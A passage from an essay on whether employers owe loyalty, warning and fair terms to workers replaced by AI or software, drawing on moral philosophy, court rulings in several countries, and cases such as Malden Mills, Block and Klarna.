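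The amounts in the table also overlap. If the insurer still owes her 28,800 in deferred pay, that sum is already part of the 62,000 she can expect to lose, because her next employer won't pay it either. The 62,000 also includes the higher wage she earned for knowing the insurer's systems. A negotiator who added a separate payment for each ground would count some of her losses two or three times.

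## Whether loyalty can limit efficient replacement

Loyalty might give the claims handler something that the other grounds don't, a reason for the insurer to keep her when a program could do her work for less. The argument has four steps:

1. People who work together for years often form a relationship that they value apart from the money.
2. Relationships like this create special obligations.
3. Those obligations give an employer reasons to keep someone, and a gain in efficiency doesn't automatically outweigh them.
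4. Nobody has such a relationship with a machine, so replacing a person needs more justification than replacing a machine.

This does not settle how much more justification an employer needs, and a large enough saving might provide it. Philosophers have mostly discussed the second and third steps in relation to families, friends and works of art. Applying them to an employer deciding on a dismissal is an inference, and it works better for some employers than for others.

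### How a relationship creates duties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes loyalty as a disposition to stick with an attachment valued for its own sake, even when doing so has disadvantages. A shopkeeper who has employed the same bookkeeper for 20 years is being loyal if he keeps her because she is the person he has run the shop with all that time, even though software would be somewhat cheaper. He is only being sensible if he keeps her because nobody cheaper can do the work.

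The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, examined what he called associative duties, the extra duties people believe they have to family, friends and fellow members of a group. His list of people thought to be owed such duties includes colleagues, co-workers and fellow union members, but not employers or their staff. He suggested, however, that people may see almost any relationship that matters to them as a source of duties, which would include the relationship between employers and staff. Someone with an associative duty should give up more to help an associate than to help a stranger, and should sometimes help the associate first even if the stranger needs help more.

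Scheffler's lecture describes these duties without defending them. In a later essay, "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997), he called reasons that come from relationships "presumptively decisive", meaning that they normally settle what a person should do unless there are weighty reasons against them.

The shopkeeper could object that he never agreed to any special duty to the bookkeeper. Scheffler calls this the voluntarist objection, which holds that special duties must come from something a person chose to do, not from a relationship alone. The objection is strong against duties to a country or a parent, since nobody chooses those. But the shopkeeper chose to hire the bookkeeper, and for 20 years he accepted whatever she did beyond her job, such as working weekends before the tax deadline. Some voluntarists would say those choices are enough to create a duty. A stricter one would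 say that he agreed to pay wages and paid them, which returns the dispute to whether the contract is all that matters.

Keller's *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007) gives the argument less support. He says people are loyal when they take someone's side from a partly emotional motive, because of a special relationship they believe they have with that person. He denies that loyalty is a virtue in itself, since people can be loyal to terrible causes, but he thinks some loyalties are obligatory. For example, he thinks grown children owe loyalty to their parents because the relationship offers them goods that could hardly exist outside it. His workplace example is the whistle-blower, who may be right to be disloyal.

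Keller's reasoning about parents suggests that employers should ask whether a job provides something valuable that couldn't exist without loyalty on both sides. The bookkeeper's job in the shop might, because she handles the money and can tell the owner he is making a mistake without fearing for her job. A large insurer gets much of the same protection from auditors and passwords.

Keller also argues that good friends tend to think better of each other than the evidence warrants. John Kleinig, reviewing *The Limits of Loyalty* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, called this a corruption of loyalty. He thought a loyal friend can see faults clearly and take care over how to mention them. Kleinig's version suits an employer better. To know what his loyalty is costing him, the shopkeeper should work out honestly what the software would save before he decides whether to forgo it.

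### Keeping something valuable when a better substitute exists

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. G. A. Cohen was a Marxist political philosopher, and his conservatism had nothing to do with party politics. He thought that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has valued the first only for the beauty it contained. Besides valuing a thing for the amount of good in it, people can value it as the particular thing it is or for its special relation to them. Cohen wasn't writing about employment. A proposal that his Oxford college accept outside funding prompted him to write, according to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's essays.

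Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, put the bias as an inequality. An existing thing x should give way to a substitute y only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y are the values of each thing, and Δ(x) is the extra weight x has because it is the particular thing that already exists. Without the bias, Δ(x) would be zero, and any improvement would justify replacing x with y. Cohen admitted that his conservatism was "an expensive taste", because it gives up some value to keep existing valuable things.

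Replacing a bookkeeper ends a working relationship but doesn't destroy her. In the inequality, x therefore has to be the way she and the shopkeeper have run the shop together, and y is the shop with the software. A saving of 10 a month wouldn't justify the change, but 2,000 a month might.

*The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes Cohen declining to say how much weight his conservative truth should have in practice. Cohen wrote that philosophers care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about their proportions. Harry objected that weighing values against one another is philosophical work too. An employer deciding whether to replace workers needs to know how much weight to give each value.

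Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, argues that Cohen's bias protects too much, including sandcastles and passing pleasures that nobody has reason to preserve. On Nebel's alternative, we have reason to preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when, and because, lasting longer would be good for it. Cutting a conversation off before it gets to the point is bad for it, but dragging it out afterwards does it no good. A career in one shop also has a natural end, at retirement. On Nebel's view, the shopkeeper may have good reason to keep the bookkeeper on until then, but none to preserve the post after she leaves. Her own good counts as well as the relationship's, and she might be better off with a decent job elsewhere.

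Nebel also discusses a version he attributes to Scheffler, in which people have reason to preserve the valuable things that they themselves value. This is awkward when applied to employers, because it gives a shopkeeper a reason to keep his bookkeeper only if he cares about her, though she would lose just as much either way.

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a Substack essay, attributes the whole intuition to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever already exists. It argues that we would feel this way about existing things even without a good reason. One way to check is to imagine that the shop already runs on software. Its owner wouldn't pay an extra 500 a month to hire a bookkeeper he had never met. That doesn't prove that bias explains his reluctance to dismiss his current bookkeeper, because he has a 20-year relationship with that person and none with the stranger. The check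 is still useful, since an employer can mistake attachment to an old routine for loyalty to a person.

Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that someone who always aims for the most valuable outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. The shopkeeper would then weigh 20 years of shared history against the saving and could easily reach the decision Cohen would recommend.

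### Whether a company can deserve loyalty or give it

Philosophers who write about loyalty in business have mostly asked what employees owe to companies. Ronald Duska argued that they owe no loyalty. According to *Loyalty in business?* (Corvino, 2002), Duska held that loyalty belongs only in relationships that call on people to make sacrifices without expecting anything back, and that working for a company isn't one of them. He concluded that a company is not a proper object of loyalty.

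Corvino replied that Duska's argument fails on either of two readings of its first premise. If the premise means that loyalty belongs only where people expect nothing in return, it is false, because friends are loyal to each other and expect help when they need it. If it instead covers any relationship that sometimes calls for sacrifices with nothing in return, friendship qualifies, but so does much employment, as when a nurse stays past the end of a shift because a colleague is ill. The second premise is then false. Corvino nevertheless agreed with Duska that loyalty gives employees no reason to keep quiet about serious wrongdoing.

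In *Employee Loyalty*, Hajdin (2005) examined Corvino's reconstruction of the argument and three others, which relied on employers' failure to return their employees' loyalty, the commercial nature of employment, and its instrumental nature (each side uses the other to get something else). He found that none of the four worked, but added that the failure of Duska's argument doesn't prove that employees owe their employers loyalty, because the burden of proof lies with those who say they do.

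*Clearing Up the Egoist Difficulty with Loyalty* (2006) rejects the assumption that loyalty needs self-sacrifice and bases loyalty on values the company and the employee share. This view makes loyalty easier to defend but less useful to the claims handler, who needs the insurer to accept a cost for her sake.

Even if Duska were right that a company is the wrong kind of thing to be loyal to, employers might still owe loyalty to workers such as the claims handler, since people are the clearest objects of loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that loyal members often expect an organisation to be loyal in return and complain when it isn't. But it is harder to see how a company could be loyal to a worker, because an organisation has no feelings of attachment apart from those of the people in it. It can have a policy, such as looking for other work for long-serving staff before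 dismissing them, and that is probably as close to loyalty as a large company can come.

Hajdin also argued that companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange can change so radically that most employees' loyalty to them is bound to be limited. Investors buy and sell the shares every day, and boards merge companies or sell off divisions. He was writing about employees' loyalty, but the problem also affects loyalty towards them. After the claims handler's 12 years, the insurer may have no senior managers who were there when she arrived.

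### When the owner or manager changes

The shopkeeper's loyalty to the bookkeeper is personal and rests on their shared history, so it doesn't pass to someone who buys the shop. But a company must still repay its bonds after its whole board has resigned, and pay that it deferred under an implicit contract is much the same kind of debt. British law generally transfers employees' contracts and length of service to whoever buys the business.

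If a sale cancelled the seller's duty altogether, however, an owner could escape it by selling to someone willing to dismiss the worker. A loyal shopkeeper should therefore think about the bookkeeper before he sells. He could accept a lower price from a buyer who promises to keep her for some years, or give her part of the proceeds. A buyer who makes that promise is bound by it, even without any history with her.

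A manager is less free than an owner to act on loyalty. The claims handler's supervisor may have worked beside her for 12 years and owe her a good deal, but he can't spend the insurer's money as if it were his own. He can argue for moving her to another department and refuse to mislead her about what will happen to her job. His successor won't share that history, so anything she is counting on should be in writing before he leaves.

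### The bookkeeper and the 50,000 employees

Suppose the bookkeeper is 61, plans to retire at 65 and earns 2,400 a month. Software and a few hours of an accountant's time would cost 1,900 a month. The shopkeeper makes 60,000 a year from the shop, so replacing her would raise his income by a tenth, for a total gain of 24,000 over the four years before she planned to retire. Over the same period, she would lose 28,800 if she found another job straight away at a quarter less pay, and 115,200 if she found nothing. Even her smaller loss is greater than his gain, so he should keep her whether or not he owes her loyalty.

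Loyalty makes a difference only when the saving is larger than the loss. At 1,700 a month for the software and the accountant, the shopkeeper would save 33,600 over four years. Suppose he is confident that his bookkeeper of 20 years would lose only 28,800. Many people would say that he should think twice about replacing her, but that he may replace a bookkeeper of the same age and prospects whom he hired last year. Since both would lose the same amount, the relationship itself must account for the difference. I find no flaw in that judgment, but it is an intuition about a gap of 4,800 between saving and loss, and it can't support conclusions about much larger gaps.

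If the software costs 200 a month, keeping her would cost the shopkeeper 26,400 a year, or 44% of his income. Loyalty hardly requires that, but it could still require him to compensate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty points out that when one loyalty rightly gives way to another, the person let down may be due an apology and compensation. The same seems fair when loyalty gives way to a large saving. Over four years he would save 105,600, so he could pay her the 28,800 she expects to lose and still keep 76,800.

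An insurer with 50,000 staff is a much harder case for the argument. The executive who buys the program has probably never met the claims handler. Her working relationships are with her supervisor and nine colleagues. They fit Scheffler's list far better than the board does, but they have little say over the program. The colleagues could offer to share the remaining work, but if there were only enough for four full-time jobs, each of the ten would get two days a week.

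The board may owe her something because of how the company has behaved, even though the board's members have no relationship with her that could create an obligation. An insurer that urged its staff to stay through a bad year, or to turn down rivals' offers out of loyalty, is in a poor position to call employment a mere transaction once the program can replace them. Ewin's *Corporate Loyalty* warns that loyalty isn't always a virtue and that managers shouldn't seek whatever loyalty they can get. An employer that doesn't intend to return its workers' loyalty has a further reason not to ask for it.

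The economist Albert Hirschman's account of loyalty suggests where such a duty would end. He saw loyalty as what keeps people in a failing institution while they try to fix it, until they see that their efforts are hopeless. By analogy, a loyal employer would look for other useful work for the claims handler and dismiss her only if an honest search failed. Neither the insurer nor the shopkeeper would have to pay someone indefinitely to do nothing.

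### Favouritism, disloyal workers, competition and paternalism

Loyalty to insiders can be unfair to outsiders. Scheffler calls this the distributive objection and illustrates it with three people, A, B and C, who start with equal duties to one another. A and B then join a group and acquire special duties to each other. Their duties to C now come second, although C still owes them as much as before. At the insurer, C might be an agency worker who handles the same claims on a temporary contract, or a policyholder who would pay less if the company cut its costs. Scheffler notes that the objection is stronger when the insiders are already better off.

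How far loyalty can justify keeping workers whom technology could replace depends on who bears the loss. A shopkeeper who keeps a worker by giving up part of his own income takes nothing from outsiders that he owed them. An insurer that protects its permanent staff by dismissing agency workers who have served as long can't make the same defence, because the agency workers have the same kind of history with the department. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006) argue in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* that no relationship is unconditionally valuable. If so, loyalty among staff would count for less at a company that had only ever hired its managers' friends.

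Employers can also fairly ask why they should be loyal to people who would leave for better pay. The legal scholar George Fletcher tested loyalty by whether someone refuses a rival's offer, and many workers would fail that test. *Rethinking loyalty* (Amble, 2005) reported that workers neither expected nor wanted to spend decades at one company, though they also didn't want to move every two or three years. But the shopkeeper can judge his bookkeeper by what she has done. If she turned down a better-paid job when the shop was struggling, she has passed Fletcher's test. Someone who has spent years applying for jobs elsewhere has a weak claim to an employer's loyalty, and would have to argue from the harm that dismissal would do.

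Competition limits what an employer owes workers out of loyalty. If every other shop in town replaces its bookkeeper with software and cuts its prices, a shopkeeper who keeps his could lose his customers and have to close, and the bookkeeper would lose her job anyway. That is a good reason not to ruin the business for her sake, but competition is a poor excuse for an owner who could keep her for 500 a month and still make 60,000 a year. An employer who blames competition should be able to show from the accounts that keeping the worker would put the business at risk.

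Even a well-meaning employer can be paternalistic. The bookkeeper might prefer 20,000 in cash to four more years of work that she knows a program could do. If the shopkeeper keeps her on without asking, he has decided for her what her loyalty deserves. She may also feel too grateful to ask for a rise or complain about her hours. He can avoid most of this by giving her the choice and putting the offer in writing, so that it doesn't depend on her staying in his favour.

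### Malden Mills

Aaron Feuerstein became the best-known loyal employer in the United States after a fire destroyed most of his factory on 11 December 1995. He was the third generation of his family to run Malden Mills, a textile company in Lawrence, Massachusetts, that made Polartec fleece. CBS News reported that nobody died, but that the mill was one of the few large employers in a town that was already desperate.

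Feuerstein could have retired or used the insurance money to rebuild somewhere with lower wages, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Loyalty Pays Off for Owner of Burned Mill* pointed out in 1997. Instead, he promised to rebuild in Lawrence and kept paying his idle workers for months. The Associated Press's *Aaron Feuerstein, famously generous mill owner, dies at 95* puts their number at 1,400, while the Press Herald puts it at nearly 3,000 and adds that he also paid for their health insurance. The Forward's *Fabled Mill Owner Works To Manufacture a Miracle* traced his decision to his Orthodox Jewish values.

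Malden Mills filed for bankruptcy in 2001. The Christian Science Monitor's *At Malden Mills, one good turn deserves another* reports that insurance had covered only three-quarters of the $400 million rebuilding cost, leaving a $100 million gap. SGB, a trade publication, wrote that Feuerstein's loyalty had "possibly" contributed to the bankruptcy.

The wages Feuerstein paid to idle workers were probably a small part of the problem. Paying 1,400 people $2,500 a month for three months would have cost $10.5 million, about a tenth of the gap, and paying 3,000 people would have cost $22.5 million. Rebuilding on that scale in Lawrence, which he did partly out of loyalty too, cost far more. But the fire would have caused some of the damage whatever he paid his staff. Skiing History's *Aaron Feuerstein* reports that the two-year rebuild opened the fleece market to competitors.

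Some people repaid Feuerstein's loyalty. After the bankruptcy filing, David Anelundi, an engineer whose master's degree the company had paid for, told The Christian Science Monitor that he would never leave Feuerstein at such a time. A sales executive said that customers had also stood by the company. Feuerstein still lost control of it, and one company's history can't establish whether loyal employers generally do better or worse than others.

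Malden Mills is also a weak guide to automation. The fire interrupted the work but didn't make it unnecessary, and Feuerstein needed experienced people when the mill reopened. Paying them for a few months was partly a way of keeping them. The insurer doesn't have that reason to keep paying the claims handler, because it doesn't expect to need her again.

The case is more useful for showing that an owner's loyalty may not bind later owners. Feuerstein had chosen to stay in Lawrence. Creditors including General Electric later took over the mill, as the columnist Steve Bailey wrote in *Downtown*, and Feuerstein tried to buy it back. By August 2004 the company had a chief executive from outside the family, Michael Spillane, formerly of Tommy Hilfiger, according to The Seattle Times' *New CEO at Malden Mills follows a legend* (2004). It filed for bankruptcy again in 2007. The Daily Herald reported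 that a private equity firm eventually bought it, closed the mill and moved the remaining work to Tennessee. Shortly before he turned 90, Feuerstein told a reporter that he would do it all again.

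## Judging whether the replacement is justified

A shopkeeper can decide privately how much he would give up to keep his bookkeeper. The insurer may have to justify replacing the claims handler to a judge, and it owes her an honest answer in any case. It should be able to answer four questions:

1. Can the program really do her job?
2. Does the insurer have to cut costs, or does it only want to?
3. Could it adapt her contract so that she still has useful work?
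4. If it offers her a different job, is the offer fair?

### Can the program do the job?

The insurer needs to know how much of the claims handler's own work the program can take over, including dealing with incomplete files and angry customers, and how much time her colleagues will spend checking its results. A good sales demonstration is not enough to establish this.

Juzgado de lo Social Nº 10 de Las Palmas de Gran Canaria (2019), a Spanish labour court, ruled against Lopesan Hotel Management, a hotel company in the Canary Islands that had dismissed an accounts clerk after 12 years. Lopesan had licensed software that chased unpaid bills and matched payments to invoices. In the dismissal letter, the company claimed that the software had taken over 70% of both tasks and had cut the time for chasing a client's bills from 15 minutes to 55 seconds.

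At the time, the software was handling the 7 biggest of about 500 clients, but Lopesan produced no records of how long the clerk had spent on them. Its figures came from a slide presentation by the consultancy Deloitte, and it called nobody from Deloitte to explain them. Judge Javier Ercilla García wrote that the software might have taken over 50% of the clerk's work, or 40%, or only 1.4% (7 out of 500).

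Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao (2026) found even less evidence in the case of a draughtsman at GHI Hornos Industriales, which makes industrial furnaces. The company told him in October 2025 that new design tools did his work in half the time. Three licences cost 4,725 euros a year, compared with his salary of 29,871. But a colleague testified that she had trained on the software and never worked with it, and GHI's technical report on its use of AI dated from June 2026, long after the dismissal. In an internal document from August 2025, GHI gave another reason for choosing the staff it was about to dismiss, their "characteristics and attitudes". The judge ruled the dismissal unfair, and GHI could appeal.

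A few weeks of timing the work with and without the software would have given both employers enough evidence. An employer who skips this risks costing a worker more than a year's pay for a saving that may not exist.

### Does the employer need the saving?

Ercilla could have decided the Las Palmas case on the missing evidence alone, but he also argued that Lopesan would have lost even if every figure in its letter had been right. The software cost 12,900 euros a year, and the clerk cost 28,412, including social security. He calculated that the software could run for 392 hours a month, compared with the clerk's 160. He held that an employer may not dismiss someone merely to gain that advantage in cost and hours.

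He gave two main reasons. Spanish law lets an employer pay lower compensation when a technical change justifies the dismissal. Ercilla saw this as an exception meant for companies in difficulty. He inferred from forecasts that automation would destroy at least 35% of jobs, and thought the rule could hardly remain an exception if that happened. He also denied that the software was a technical change at all. A photographer who moves from film to digital changes tools, but the software replaced the clerk by doing her work, so calling it a change of tools would treat her as a tool.

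Jurado Segovia (2020), in *Robotización/automatización y despido objetivo por causas técnicas (Art. 52 c ET)*, objects that this reading fits neither the letter nor the spirit of current Spanish law. Ercilla acknowledged that a 2012 reform had removed the requirement that cutting the job be necessary, and he relied on a dissenting opinion from 2006. Spanish courts had also accepted earlier dismissals in which machines replaced human work, such as when a food company bought a machine that sorted vegetables by colour and shape, and when a construction company began sending surveyors' measurements straight to its computers. Jurado Segovia has the better legal argument. The forecasts Ercilla used also estimate how many jobs are at risk of automation, not how many will disappear.

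In Tribunale di Roma (2025), an Italian judge ruled for the employer, but the company was close to collapse. The cybersecurity company had dismissed a graphic designer in May 2023, after she had worked there for just over a year. By then, new investment had stopped, the landlord was evicting the company over unpaid rent, and it had begun a formal procedure for companies in crisis. Her manager testified that he had taken over more and more of her work himself, using AI tools that were fast, cheap and good.

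Judge Paola Lucarelli asked whether the company's need was real, whether it had directly caused the dismissal, and whether the company had another post the designer could fill. The remaining posts were all occupied, and the company's main products needed software developers and security analysts. The judge ruled against the designer, but the company had dismissed her because of its crisis, and AI only made it easier to manage without her. The ruling therefore gives little support to an employer whose only reason is that AI is cheaper. Presutto (2026), in *Licenziamento e automazione intelligente*, calls the result a straightforward application of settled principles.

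An Italian employer doesn't always need a crisis to justify a dismissal. Rosati (2026), in *Quando l'intelligenza artificiale entra nel licenziamento*, cites the 1966 statute that allows dismissal for reasons connected with production and the organisation of work. Italy's highest court held in 2016 that a reorganisation meant to raise profits can be such a reason, as long as the employer actually eliminates the job.

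The French Labour Code lists technological change as a ground for dismissal alongside economic difficulties and reorganisations needed to stay competitive. Because it is a separate ground, a healthy company can rely on it. The employer must first make every effort to train the worker, adapt the job and find other work in the company.

British tribunals are the most reluctant to question the business case. The Employment Rights Act 1996 defines redundancy to include an actual or expected fall in the employer's need for employees to do a particular kind of work. If a program handles the claims, the insurer needs fewer claims handlers, even if it receives more claims than before. In *Moon v Homeworthy Furniture* (1976), workers argued that their factory was viable and should have stayed open, but the appeal tribunal refused to consider whether it was. Tribunals do check that redundancy was the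 real reason and that the employer acted reasonably in carrying it out, so GHI's note about attitudes would have caused it trouble in Britain too.

### Should profit be enough?

The moral case for requiring that dismissals be necessary is that they do serious harm, and a little more profit seems a poor reason for it. Orlando's argument about downsizing by profitable companies supports a similar conclusion. Such a rule would also give workers bargaining power, since an employer that can't dismiss them without their agreement has to share the savings.

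But a strict rule would favour the wrong employers. A failing insurer could dismiss the claims handler despite having little money to compensate her. A profitable one could easily compensate her but would have to keep paying for work it no longer needed until competitors had weakened it enough to pass the test. It makes more sense to let both replace her and to expect better terms from the profitable one.

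The Spanish remedy already works somewhat like this. An employer that loses can usually choose between taking the worker back and paying higher compensation. GHI had already paid the draughtsman 6,453 euros, and losing meant paying another 5,878 if it didn't want him back. By its own figures, replacing him saved about 25,000 euros a year, so the extra payment would use up less than three months' savings. For a company in that position, the legal test makes dismissal more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

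Employers often say that their rivals leave them no choice. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model of competing companies that casts doubt on this defence. Each company chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves s in wages, but the displaced worker then spends ℓ less on the industry's products, a loss that all N companies share equally. Each further task is also harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. As long as the answers fall between 0 and 1,

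Best choice for one company: α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

Best choice for all companies together: α = (s − ℓ) / k

With more than one company, the first figure is higher, so companies automate more than is good even for their owners. But the first formula doesn't depend on what rivals do. In the basic model, a company would automate just as much if none of its competitors did, so they don't force it to automate. In real markets, a rival can also use its savings to cut prices and take customers, which the basic model leaves out. The insurer could then need to automate, but it would have to show lost policies or a credible forecast of them.

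### Could the contract be adapted? Zhou's case in Hangzhou

China's Labor Contract Law lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. A court in Hangzhou applied this rule to a man it identified only as Zhou, and published the case on 28 April 2026.

EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. He matched users' queries with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and filtered out content that was illegal or breached privacy. Language models later took over this work. The company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan, and when he refused, it dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation.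 According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, he learned only during arbitration that the company had tried to move him because AI could do his work.

Zhou won at arbitration. The company sued and lost, first in the district court and then on appeal. The appeal court held that a major change usually means something like a relocation or a merger, and that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform. Chen and Qin report in *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* that the court explained that a company adopts AI by choice, to stay competitive. The court also found that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable offer.

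Sixth Tone reports an award of over 260,000 yuan, a little more than ten months of Zhou's old pay. EHangzhou says the company had offered more than that in compensation, and neither outlet reconciles the two figures. The case is therefore better evidence of what counts as a valid reason in China than of what a worker gains by going to court.

Arbitrators in Beijing had used similar reasoning in the case of Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009 and lost his job when his employer switched to automated collection. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确* (2025) gives the local definition of a major change as one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, and that makes the contract impossible to carry out or so expensive that carrying it out would be plainly unfair. The arbitrators held that Liu's employer had passed an ordinary risk of new technology on to him.

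Choice can't be the whole distinction, though, because companies also choose to merge. The argument that the change was foreseeable is stronger for recent hires than for Liu, since few people in 2009 expected AI to draw maps, although a mapping company could expect some technical progress. The weakest reason came from Shi Guoqiang, the judge in Zhou's case. eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* quotes him as doubting that AI can yet "substantially replace human workers". If the ruling depended on that doubt, it would become harder to defend as the technology improved.

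Under the ruling, Chinese employers may still automate, and they can agree on new terms or a paid departure with the worker. Chen and Qin report that the court advised companies to retrain people for more advanced work first. If a company has to move someone, it should make a reasonable offer and cover extra travel or housing costs.

Swezey (2026) reports in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* that the court also said, more broadly, that companies can't unilaterally lay off staff or cut their pay because of technological progress. But the Labor Contract Law has a separate procedure for laying off at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, and it lists major technological innovation among the grounds. A company can use that ground only if it has changed contracts where it could and still needs to cut jobs. Zhou's case concerned one man, and a local court's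 published example doesn't bind courts elsewhere in China.

The table applies these laws to the claims handler. It assumes that the insurer is profitable and the program works.

| Country | Could the insurer dismiss her to save 33,600 a year? |
|---|---|
| United States | Yes. Under employment at will it needs no reason |
| Britain | Yes, if it needs fewer claims handlers and acts reasonably |
| France | Yes, after serious efforts to train her, adapt her job and find her another |
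| Italy | Yes, if her job has really gone and no other suitable post exists |
| Spain | Probably, though the Las Palmas judge would say no |
| China | Probably not on her own, but possibly as part of a collective layoff |

### Is the alternative a fair one?

The Hangzhou court didn't specify how large a pay cut would have been reasonable. One way to judge an offer is to compare the pay cut with what the worker could expect to lose if the employer dismissed her.

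A 40% cut like the one Zhou refused would take the claims handler from 4,000 a month to 2,400, or 19,200 less a year. In just over three years she would lose more than the 62,000 she can expect to lose through dismissal. To find the cut at which the two losses are equal, suppose she works 20 more years and discount later losses at 5% a year, as Davis and von Wachter did. Losing 1 a year then costs her 13.1 in total, so

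Break-even cut = 62,000 / (48,000 × 13.1) ≈ 10%

If the lower pay is permanent, any cut above about 10% would leave the worker worse off on average than dismissal. This is only a rough guide, because she may value the security of a job she already has, and she can keep looking for a better one while she does it. But it suggests that an offer to keep her on at 40% less pay is no better for her than dismissal.

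An employer may be justified in paying only 2,400 a month if the new job is worth no more and nobody else doing it earns more, but her refusal can still be reasonable. If she would lose her compensation by turning the job down, the insurer could make a poor offer just to avoid paying her. She should be free to refuse a large pay cut and still receive whatever a dismissed worker would get.

### Block's decision to cut nearly half its staff

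Block, the US company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, laid off nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. He predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion".

Block didn't need the money to survive. Dorsey told staff that the business was strong, and the company reported gross profit 24% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Its shares rose more than 20% in after-hours trading. Ercilla would have ruled against such a dismissal, but US law didn't require Block to give a reason.

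It is harder to tell whether AI could do the work. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and almost 13,000 four years later, and Dorsey acknowledged that it had hired too many people during the pandemic, so it could probably have cut many jobs without AI. The rise in the share price doesn't show which explanation is right, because shareholders gain from a smaller wage bill either way. The difference matters to the people who lost their jobs, because they have a stronger claim to compensation if the cause was a manager's mistake.

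Dorsey defended making one large cut by arguing that repeated layoffs damage morale and trust. That is a reasonable concern for those who stay. But dismissing thousands of people at once leaves little time to find out whose jobs the company could have adapted, and it rules out waiting for people to leave voluntarily.

Block's exit terms were generous by US standards. It offered 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, six months of health cover and $5,000. Someone with the claims handler's 12 years of service would have received 32 weeks' pay, four times as many weeks as the Youngstown steelworkers received after ten years. On her salary, that is about 29,500, or nearly half her expected loss.

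The evidence so far is against Dorsey's prediction. US employers have announced far fewer job cuts in 2026 than a year earlier, and they attribute only about a fifth of them to AI. Many companies may instead be replacing people by not hiring, but most have not followed Block in cutting half their staff.

### When an employer decides too early

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In its first month, the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said customers now resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting human agents again.

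Klarna's early figures mostly measured volume and speed, and a customer who gives up after two minutes can look like a quick success. It also reported fewer repeat inquiries, which is better evidence, but a month of data is too little to show how customers with unusual problems will fare. Klarna kept the assistant for most conversations, so it had misjudged only the harder part of the work.

When Klarna started hiring again, the people it hired may not have been those who had lost work. Outside contractors employed many of its customer service agents, and its own workforce shrank largely through attrition. Siemiatkowski compared the new arrangement, in which agents work from home at flexible hours, to Uber's. Anyone who had lost a regular job and came back on those terms would have borne some of the consequences of the company's mistake.

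Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a more obvious mistake. In July 2025 it told 45 customer service staff that their jobs were redundant because a voice bot had reduced calls. Their union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

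Overtime, managers doing the work themselves and advertisements for similar jobs are all signs that an employer decided too soon. A trial would reveal most of these problems before anyone leaves. Running the program alongside the claims handler for three months would cost the insurer an extra 12,000 in pay. Her expected loss is 62,000, so the trial is worth the cost if there is at least a one-in-five chance that the program will fail and she will keep her job. The insurer could save most of that money by running the trial during her notice period and, if the program failed, withdrawing the notice with her agreement. If it discovered the failure only after she had left, it should offer her the job before advertising it, on her old pay and with her 12 years' service intact.

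## Giving notice, stating the reason and consulting

Suppose the trial goes well, and the insurer concludes that the program leaves enough work for only four of its ten claims handlers. It now owes the handlers a warning in time to act on it, the real reason, and a chance to be heard before the decision is final. An employer can meet one of these duties while neglecting the others. For example, it might give six months' notice but lie about the reason, or give the true reason only on the morning it dismisses people.

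### Warning workers in time

The insurer knows something that would change the claims handler's plans, and it can easily tell her. With a few months' warning, she could put off replacing her car, apply for other jobs while she still has one, or start a course. Even a day's warning would have let Frank Georges, the Youngstown steelworker, pull out of buying his house. Someone hired last year has as good a claim to a warning as someone with 12 years' service, because the newer worker may be about to move across the country for the job.

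It is harder to say when the duty begins. An employer that announced every software trial would frighten people over projects that come to nothing, and some would leave jobs that were never at risk. But an employer that waits until it has signed the contract gives no warning during the months when it would be most useful. A reasonable test is whether a sensible employee would plan differently if she knew what management knows. A one-in-three chance of losing her job within a year would surely change her plans. Managers who can't yet tell staff what they know can at least avoid assuring them that their jobs are safe.

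Employers object that workers who are given notice will leave while the company still needs them. The usual answer is a bonus for staying. If the insurer offered all ten claims handlers two months' pay to stay until the program took over, it would spend 80,000. Replacing six of them saves 16,800 a month, so the bonuses would use up just under five months' savings. That is a real cost, but an employer who avoids it through secrecy does so by keeping people who would leave if they knew the truth.

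Sabotage is a more serious worry in some jobs, such as that of a claims handler who can approve payments and see customers' medical records. The insurer can withdraw her access and keep paying her until the notice period ends, an arrangement the British call garden leave. The insurer loses her work during that time but doesn't have to hide from her that her job is ending.

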